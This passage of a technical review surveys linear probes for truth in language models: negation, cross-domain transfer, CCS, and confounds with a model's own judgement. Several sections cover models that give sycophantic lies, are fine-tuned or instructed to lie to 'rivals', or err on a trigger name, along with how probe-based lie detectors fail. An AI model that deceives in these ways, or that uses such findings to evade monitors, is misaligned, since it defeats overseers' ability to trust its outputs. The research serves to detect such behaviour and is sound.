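In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured this geometry in Qwen2.5-1.5B by writing each fact in all four forms. On facts outside the training data, the affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 for affirmative statements and 0.079 for negated ones. The sum of the affirmative and negated directions scored 0.954 on the negated statements. Vicidomini also searched for the direction of greatest difference within pairs of statements, without labeling which statements were negated. The resulting direction closely matched the polarity direction (cosine similarity 0.96) but not the truth direction (0.16). A stronger signal such as polarity can hide the truth direction, just as word length can interfere with the search for parallel relations.

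The relative strength of the two directions changes from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that the polarity direction explained about 38 per cent of the variance related to truth at layer 7, and the general truth direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33 per cent. In later middle layers, the truth direction explained more than the polarity direction. Probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, but this failure disappeared in the middle layers. One would expect this if the model first computes whether the city and country match and only then takes account of "not".

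The choice of layer cannot explain the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found, because their probes used layers near the end of the network. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the explanation lies in the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions:

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
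|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as transfer, which is a low bar. They also used only one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B it was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. A later layer might have transferred better. Still, the trend fits Marks and Tegmark's observation that statements with "larger than" and "smaller than" separated in opposite directions in their 13-billion-parameter model but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter one.

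Other logical forms gave similar results. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single statements did better than chance on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", and for three topics they did clearly better with "and". Poulis and colleagues tested statements that require longer calculations, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", which takes five lookups and a count. Probes could decode the truth of simple facts in earlier layers than the truth of these statements or of arithmetic equations, and truth directions were less reliable when the model had to compute intermediate results.

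### Nearly orthogonal directions across tasks

The probes described so far classified statements in the model's input as true or false. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) instead used probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. They trained a separate probe on each of seven collections of questions, including general knowledge, biology and mathematics. In the main experiment, they took activations from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct at the token that ends the answer.

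Probes for similar general-knowledge questions transferred to each other, but those for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The researchers call this near-orthogonal, which is a loose use of the term because unrelated directions in a layer this wide have a similarity close to 0. A similarity of 0.4 would mean that the probes have a good deal in common.

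Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes and found that probes for different tasks used mostly different coordinates. This is weak evidence of separate truth signals, because sparse probes can transfer without sharing any coordinates, as Cavus and colleagues' hallucination probes did.

Training a probe on six tasks and testing it on the seventh gave a more convincing result. The probe did much worse than one trained on the seventh task itself, and no weighted sum of the other six tasks' directions closed the gap. But a probe trained on all seven tasks did nearly as well as the separate probes for each task. One direction can therefore work for every task in the training data and still fail on a new one.

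### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that general and specific truth directions exist side by side in the same model. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and first collected true and false examples of five kinds:

- **Definitional:** "A triangle has three sides."
- **Empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
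- **Logical:** "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- **Fictional:** "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
- **Ethical:** whether an action, such as telling a jury the correct information, is wrong.

They added a collection of sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. The model first answered science questions without any context, then answered them again after a user with an impressive CV had named a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the second answer as a lie. They paired each lie with a comparison case that had the same question and CV, but in which the user preferred the model's original answer.

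In another collection, the model is asked to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement counts as a lie here because it goes against what the user expects. A probe for literal truth should therefore score near 0 on these labels, and a probe for honesty towards the user should score near 1.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the kind it was trained on. The probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on each other's examples. For instance, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on both the sycophantic lies and the reversed expectations, and a probe trained on the reversed expectations scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the collections together, and it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe.

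Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that the narrower probes failed to find it. However, a probe trained jointly on two domains can work even if they share no signal. Suppose true and false facts differ only in the first coordinate of the activation, and honest and sycophantic answers differ only in the second. A joint probe could learn the direction $(1, 1)$ and classify everything correctly. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that their general directions may be sums of specific ones.

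### When two probe directions agree

Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension equal weight, but activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A large difference between two probes doesn't matter in a direction where the activations barely vary. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

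Two probes with weights $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ have an ordinary cosine of $(1 - 9)/10 = -0.8$, so they seem nearly opposite. If the first coordinate has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is $(100 - 9)/(100 + 9) \approx 0.83$, so the probes mostly agree on this data.

Across pairs of training and test sets, the weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well a probe transferred ($R^2 = 0.98$), while ordinary cosine explained 56 per cent. The close fit is partly expected, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on the test domain and ranks its examples almost perfectly, so any probe with strongly correlated scores must rank them well too. Calculating the weighted cosine requires this second probe, so researchers can't use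 it to predict whether a probe will work in a new domain until they have labels from that domain. But the results show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence of separate truth signals, which weakens the geometric part of Azizian and colleagues' argument.

### Removing the general directions

To separate general from specific directions, Ying and colleagues applied iterative nullspace projection in stages, starting with probes trained on all domains together. The first direction they removed had an accuracy between 85 and 100 per cent, depending on the domain. They also removed directions that only some domains shared, then trained new probes on what was left, one domain at a time. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in most others.

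They also used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly in their own domains, but they stopped transferring to some domains while still transferring to others. This suggests that many directions are shared by several kinds of truth, but not all.

The domain-specific directions may not be about truth. Once the researchers have removed what the domains share, anything that still separates true from false examples in one domain will look domain-specific, including a quirk in how the false examples were written. A language model wrote most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced such quirks.

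Steering gives some evidence about which directions matter to the model. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured how far steering changed the difference

$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{wrong})$$

Specific directions raised the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, since an increase of 0.05 multiplies the ratio by only about 1.05. The specific directions that helped did so mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but it raised the wrong answer's probability by a larger factor.

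If this result holds up, the direction that best detects falsehoods across domains is not one the model relies on to answer correctly. A monitor could still use it, but strengthening it would not make the model more truthful. But there is a simpler explanation for part of the difference. The test contained only factual questions, while the general direction also came from sycophancy data, and the direction specific to sycophancy worsened the answers even more.

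Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, also found that different directions can work better for detection and for steering. For deception, logistic regression gave the better detector and the difference of means gave the better steering vector. For sycophancy, the results were reversed, which they attribute partly to the data.

### Standards for belief

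A direction that separates true from false statements need not resemble a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for belief that a representation can meet to varying degrees.

**Accuracy** requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Simple facts about cities are suitable for testing this, and many probes pass. The correctness labels in Azizian and colleagues' experiment are less suitable. If a model believes its own wrong answer, a good belief probe should score that answer as true, but that score is counted as an error under these labels. Poor transfer between their tasks is therefore evidence about detecting mistakes, and only indirectly about belief.

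**Coherence** requires the representation to be consistent with logic and meaning. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same score, and a statement and its negation should get opposite scores. The directions that Levinstein and Herrmann tested fail this requirement badly. The general truth direction in the middle layers of larger models handles "not" much better. For "and" and "or", most of the evidence shows only that probes beat chance, which is far short of coherence.

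**Uniformity** requires the same way of reading the representation to work across subjects, so a direction whose sign has to be reversed for some of them does not qualify. The transfer among the five kinds of truth is good evidence of uniformity. But some of the statements are about fiction, and a direction that treats Frodo's journey and the boiling point of water alike may represent what a well-informed author would write, which is not quite a belief about the world.

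The failure on sycophantic lies is evidence against uniformity only if the model still believes its first answer. It may not, since the user claims to be an expert and deferring to an expert can be reasonable. The model switched less often when its first answer was confident or correct, as one would expect if it sometimes changed its mind. However, probes trained on sycophancy could distinguish the switched answers from the unchanged ones, so the activations do differ in some way.

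Sycophancy may not be a single thing either. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) found in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* that five sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, with good transfer within each group and poor transfer between them. Their test sets had only 22 to 40 examples each.

When a model plays a role, it is also unclear whose beliefs a probe detects. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, especially at separating correct from incorrect answers by the same character. A model playing a conspiracy theorist may need to represent both what is true and what the character thinks, and a direction learned from plain statements may not distinguish them.

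**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation when it generates text. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of someone leaving the house in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should become less likely to recommend the umbrella. Marks and Tegmark's intervention changed only whether the model marked a statement TRUE or FALSE, which is a narrower effect. Ying and colleagues' steering test is closer to this standard because the model had to answer factual questions. But the direction that worked in every domain made the answers slightly worse, and the directions that improved them each worked mostly in one domain, so neither kind met both uniformity and use.

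## Separating truth from labels that coincide with it

A probe trained on true and false statements can use anything that distinguishes the two groups, and truth is rarely the only difference. If another property has the same value as truth on every training example, labeling the examples by either property gives the same labels and therefore the same probe. Neither the probe's weights nor its accuracy on similar data can then show which property it detects. A control task with random labels doesn't help, because both are real properties of the statements and a probe can learn either.

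Several properties often accompany truth:

| Property | Case where it differs from truth |
|---|---|
| How likely the text is | a popular misconception |
| The answer that the task calls for | a game that rewards a false answer |
| The model's own judgement | a correct answer that the model rejects |
| The length of the answer | a long, detailed wrong answer |
| What a speaker believes | a character who is mistaken |

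Even imperfect agreement between truth and another label can make the two hard to separate. In Marks and Tegmark's Spanish translations, for instance, truth and likelihood agreed so closely that few examples could be used to distinguish them.

### Contrast-consistent search

One response is to look, without labels, for a direction that behaves as truth should. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

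CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The most obvious difference between the two activations is the last word. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises the average over all pairs of

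$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 also meets this condition, so the second term rewards confidence. If $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the loss is $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, compared with 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so in their tests Burns and colleagues tried both and kept the more accurate one. CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels.

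In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers dropped from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS stayed above 80. Correctly answered questions affected the model in much the same way, so the prompts may have been unusual rather than misleading, and the result may not show that CCS tracks the truth when the model's output doesn't.

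Burns and colleagues justify the method by arguing that few other features of a language model are likely to be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss can't support that argument. Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, and set

$$p^+ = h, \qquad p^- = 1 - h$$

The two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is 0, its minimum. For example, let $h$ be 1 for questions that mention an animal. The probe then answers "yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?". The loss doesn't penalise this, because it compares only the two answers to the same question.

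The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined the property and the last word into a feature for whether they match. If the activations instead stored "mentions an animal" and "ends with Yes" along separate directions, subtracting the averages would remove the second, and a probe reading the first would give both texts in a pair the same probability, which the loss penalises.

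### Finding Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method in practice by giving Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, CCS and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the random word perfectly.

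A more realistic version introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then added "Alice thinks it is positive" or its opposite, again at random. The unsupervised methods now predicted Alice's opinion, mostly regardless of the review's sentiment. Probes trained with labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the model's activations contained that information, but Alice's opinion was more prominent in them.

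Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's sentence matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than an opinion. Their next experiment makes this explanation less likely. The model had to choose the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice, an anti-capitalist, giving the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. Alice stated no view on the final text. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, still gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while getting other topics right. The two other methods mostly gave the correct topic. But the final line began "Alice says", so the answer Alice would give was also the likeliest continuation, and this experiment can't show which of the two the probes detected.

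Further requirements, such as that the probe not call cats both mammals and reptiles, would exclude the animal probe but might not exclude one that tracks Alice's beliefs. A character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, and representing them would help a model predict what people write. The consistency requirement also seems to contribute little to accuracy. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, taking the direction in which the paired activations differed most gave 70.1 per cent accuracy, close to the 71.2 per cent for CCS.

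Later tests with other methods had similar results. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B judge solutions to mathematics problems. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

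Canavan and colleagues also used political statements whose factual correctness was uncorrelated with their political leaning. Nearly all methods that had no labels for these statements made predictions that matched political leaning better than correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness. One of these methods was a probe trained with correct labels on simple number comparisons, so labels from an easy task may not be enough to make a probe track truth in a harder one.

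### Truth and the model's output

Supervised probes have the same ambiguity whenever the model answers all the training questions correctly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately created this situation by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. For example, when "Bob" appears in an addition problem, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

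On Alice's prompts, the correct answer matches the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them could be detecting either. The two differ on Bob's prompts. There, probes in the middle layers mostly continued to track the correct answer, while probes in later layers sometimes tracked the model's answer. When trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, the best method had an average AUROC of 0.79 for truth. A probe trained on Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The training labels were equally ambiguous at every layer, so the difference between layers must come from the activations.

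### The secret bit

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a simpler case in which one can work out exactly what the ambiguity does to the scores. The prompt states a secret bit, as in "The access flag is currently set to 1", and a speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite:

| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer |
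|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In every trial, the prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1, and the model replies with one of those letters. A probe therefore can't predict the prescribed answer just from the letter the model is about to write.

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same. Training a probe for one is training a probe for the other, so both have the same score $s$ on any later trial. On rival trials, every example that is positive for truth is negative for the prescribed answer, and vice versa. Take a rival trial $i$ with a true bit of 1 and a rival trial $j$ with a true bit of 0. The pair counts towards the AUROC for truth if $s_i > s_j$, and towards the AUROC for the prescribed answer if $s_j > s_i$. A tie counts as half for each. Every pair thus contributes exactly 1 to the two counts together,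 and

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

For example, suppose two rival trials with a true bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.6, and two with a true bit of 0 score 0.7 and 0.4. The trial with a true bit of 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs, 0.6 and 0.4, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.75, because its labels are the opposite of the true bits on rival trials. The two AUROCs therefore sum to 1 for any model or layer.

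Jayabahu then compared probes trained only on ally trials with probes trained on both kinds, using the true bit as the label each time. These are the AUROCs for truth on new rival trials, at the last layer:

| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | Trained on allies only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for lying to rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to lie to rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
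| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for lying to rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded with other training settings | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The figures for Gemma are averages over three training runs. The first probe has an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer, but the second probe recovers the true bit perfectly from the same activations. A very low score from a probe trained only on truthful cases is therefore no evidence that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

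A probe trained on allies doesn't have to follow the prescribed answer, and in the last row it mostly tracked the truth. That model gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so about half of those answers were false by coincidence. The labels are compatible with both the truth and the prescribed answer, so which one the probe tracks depends on the model and its activations.

For the second probe to succeed, the activations must contain something closer to the true bit than the prescribed answer and the speaker's role. As with a disc's colour in Othello, no linear probe can compute the true bit from those two facts alone. Reversing the sign of the first probe would not work either, because the reversed probe would rank the rival trials correctly but the ally trials backwards, and the second probe was trained to fit both.

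Ordinary validation would not have exposed the ambiguity. In another experiment, Jayabahu applied two probes to the same Llama model under the same instructions. The first probe was fitted to ally trials with those instructions, and the second to ally trials with different instructions. Both classified new ally trials without error, but on the same rival trials the first had an AUROC for truth of 0.080 and the second had one of 0.986.

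The result is a limited test of truth because the prompt states the bit, so the second probe may be reading a retained copy of the text. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. There, a probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was not reading a copied token, but none of the models lied reliably in this version.

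The second probe was also trained on more data, about 700 examples against 350. More ally trials could not have made the two labels differ, but without a comparison at equal size it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating them. The second probe also needed labelled examples of the model lying, which may not be available in practice. The unsupervised methods do not remove the need for labels. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on all of Alice's and Bob's questions instead of only Alice's easy ones, it recovered 15 per cent of the gap between following Bob's errors and following the truth, down from 54 per cent. Adding cases where the labels differ seems to help only if someone supplies the right labels.

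The AUROCs don't show that the model uses the bit the probe reads. Jayabahu's steering experiments don't settle this, because they pushed every activation in the same direction and so could not distinguish changing the bit from favouring one answer.

### Correct answers that the model rejects

In the secret-bit game, the researcher decides when truth and the prescribed answer differ. A model's own judgement is harder to control, but researchers can collect cases where it is wrong. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer each question eight times and kept one correct and one wrong answer. Each model then judged whether its answer was correct. Lu took the activations from the end of the answer, before the model was asked to judge it.

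We can distinguish a probe for correctness from a probe for the model's judgement by comparing their scores on correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it accepts. A probe for correctness should score the correct answers higher, and a probe for the model's judgement should do the opposite. Lu computed the difference of means between correct and wrong answers on mathematics problems and tested it on questions about films, then did the reverse. In all eight tests, wrong answers that the model accepted tended to score higher than correct ones that it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874, so the direction followed the model's judgement even though it was computed from correctness labels.

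Lu then tried to separate the two by balancing the labels. Let $\mu$ be the average activation for each combination of correct or wrong with accepted or rejected. The direction for correctness is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{\text{correct, accepted}} - \mu_{\text{wrong, accepted}}) + (\mu_{\text{correct, rejected}} - \mu_{\text{wrong, rejected}})\big]$$

so each difference compares answers that received the same judgement. A second direction, for judgement, compares accepted with rejected answers in the same way. Tested on the other subject's conflicting cases, the direction for judgement had AUROCs between 0.572 and 0.928. The direction for correctness scored between 0.167 and 0.441, below chance, so even this direction still tended to follow the model's judgement. One possible reason is that "accepted" covers a range of confidence. If the model accepts correct answers more firmly than wrong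 ones, comparing the two still picks up how firmly it accepts them. The gap between the two directions remained after adjusting for the answers' length and likelihood, so these two properties don't explain it.

The direction does worst on the model's confident mistakes, which counts against calling it a detector of correct answers. I don't think this counts against the idea that models represent what they treat as true, since a good belief probe should make the same mistakes as the model.

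### Four classes instead of two

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove shortcuts such as answer length by changing what the probe has to predict. They collected a model's answers to trivia questions and added the word "True" or "False" after each. The target is whether the added word is right about the answer:

| Answer | Added word | Target |
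|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | 1 |
| Correct | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

The four classes are equally common in training. Even if correct answers are usually short, half of the short answers have a target of 1 and half have a target of 0, so length alone does not predict the target. The same applies to the added word and to any other property of the question and answer.

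The researchers trained probes on one dataset, TriviaQA, and tested them on two others, HaluEval and PopQA, without retraining. The table gives AUROCs for a probe with three hidden layers, for whichever of three linear probes did best on that test, and for a multilayer probe trained in the usual way to predict whether the answer is correct:

| Model | Test | Four classes, multilayer | Four classes, best linear | Correct or wrong, multilayer |
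|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The four-class multilayer probe beat the usual probe in five of the six tests, although on TriviaQA itself the usual probe did better for two of the three models. One would expect this if the usual labels had let the probe learn shortcuts specific to TriviaQA. But the usual probes read the end of the answer and the four-class probes read the added word, so position could also explain the difference.

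Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single direction misses part of the signal, because their multilayer probe outperformed linear ones. This is hard to judge from their design, since the probes predict whether two binary facts agree, namely whether the answer is correct and whether the added word is "True". If the activations stored each fact along its own direction, only the multilayer probe could compute whether they agree, as in the earlier example with quotation marks and conversion calls. It would then outperform the linear probes even though a single direction captured correctness perfectly.

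The same ability lets a multilayer probe use shortcuts again. If 80 per cent of correct answers are short and 80 per cent of wrong ones are long, the probe can predict 1 for "short and True" or "long and False" and 0 otherwise. It would be right 80 per cent of the time with length as its only evidence of correctness. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may combine features in this way and so remain open to these shortcuts.

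The linear probes are therefore better evidence, despite their lower scores. A linear probe that only sums a score for length and a score for the added word has an AUROC of 0.5 on balanced data. The 0.70 for Gemma on HaluEval means the model itself has combined the added word with something about the answer. That could be whether the answer is correct, or merely whether "True" is the word the model predicts next.

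Researchers could also balance length, so that correct and wrong answers are equally often short. This would remove that shortcut for any probe, including a multilayer one. They could control for likelihood by pairing correct and wrong answers to which the model assigned equal probability. To separate correctness from the model's own judgement, they could test the four-class probes on answers like those Lu collected, where the two differ.
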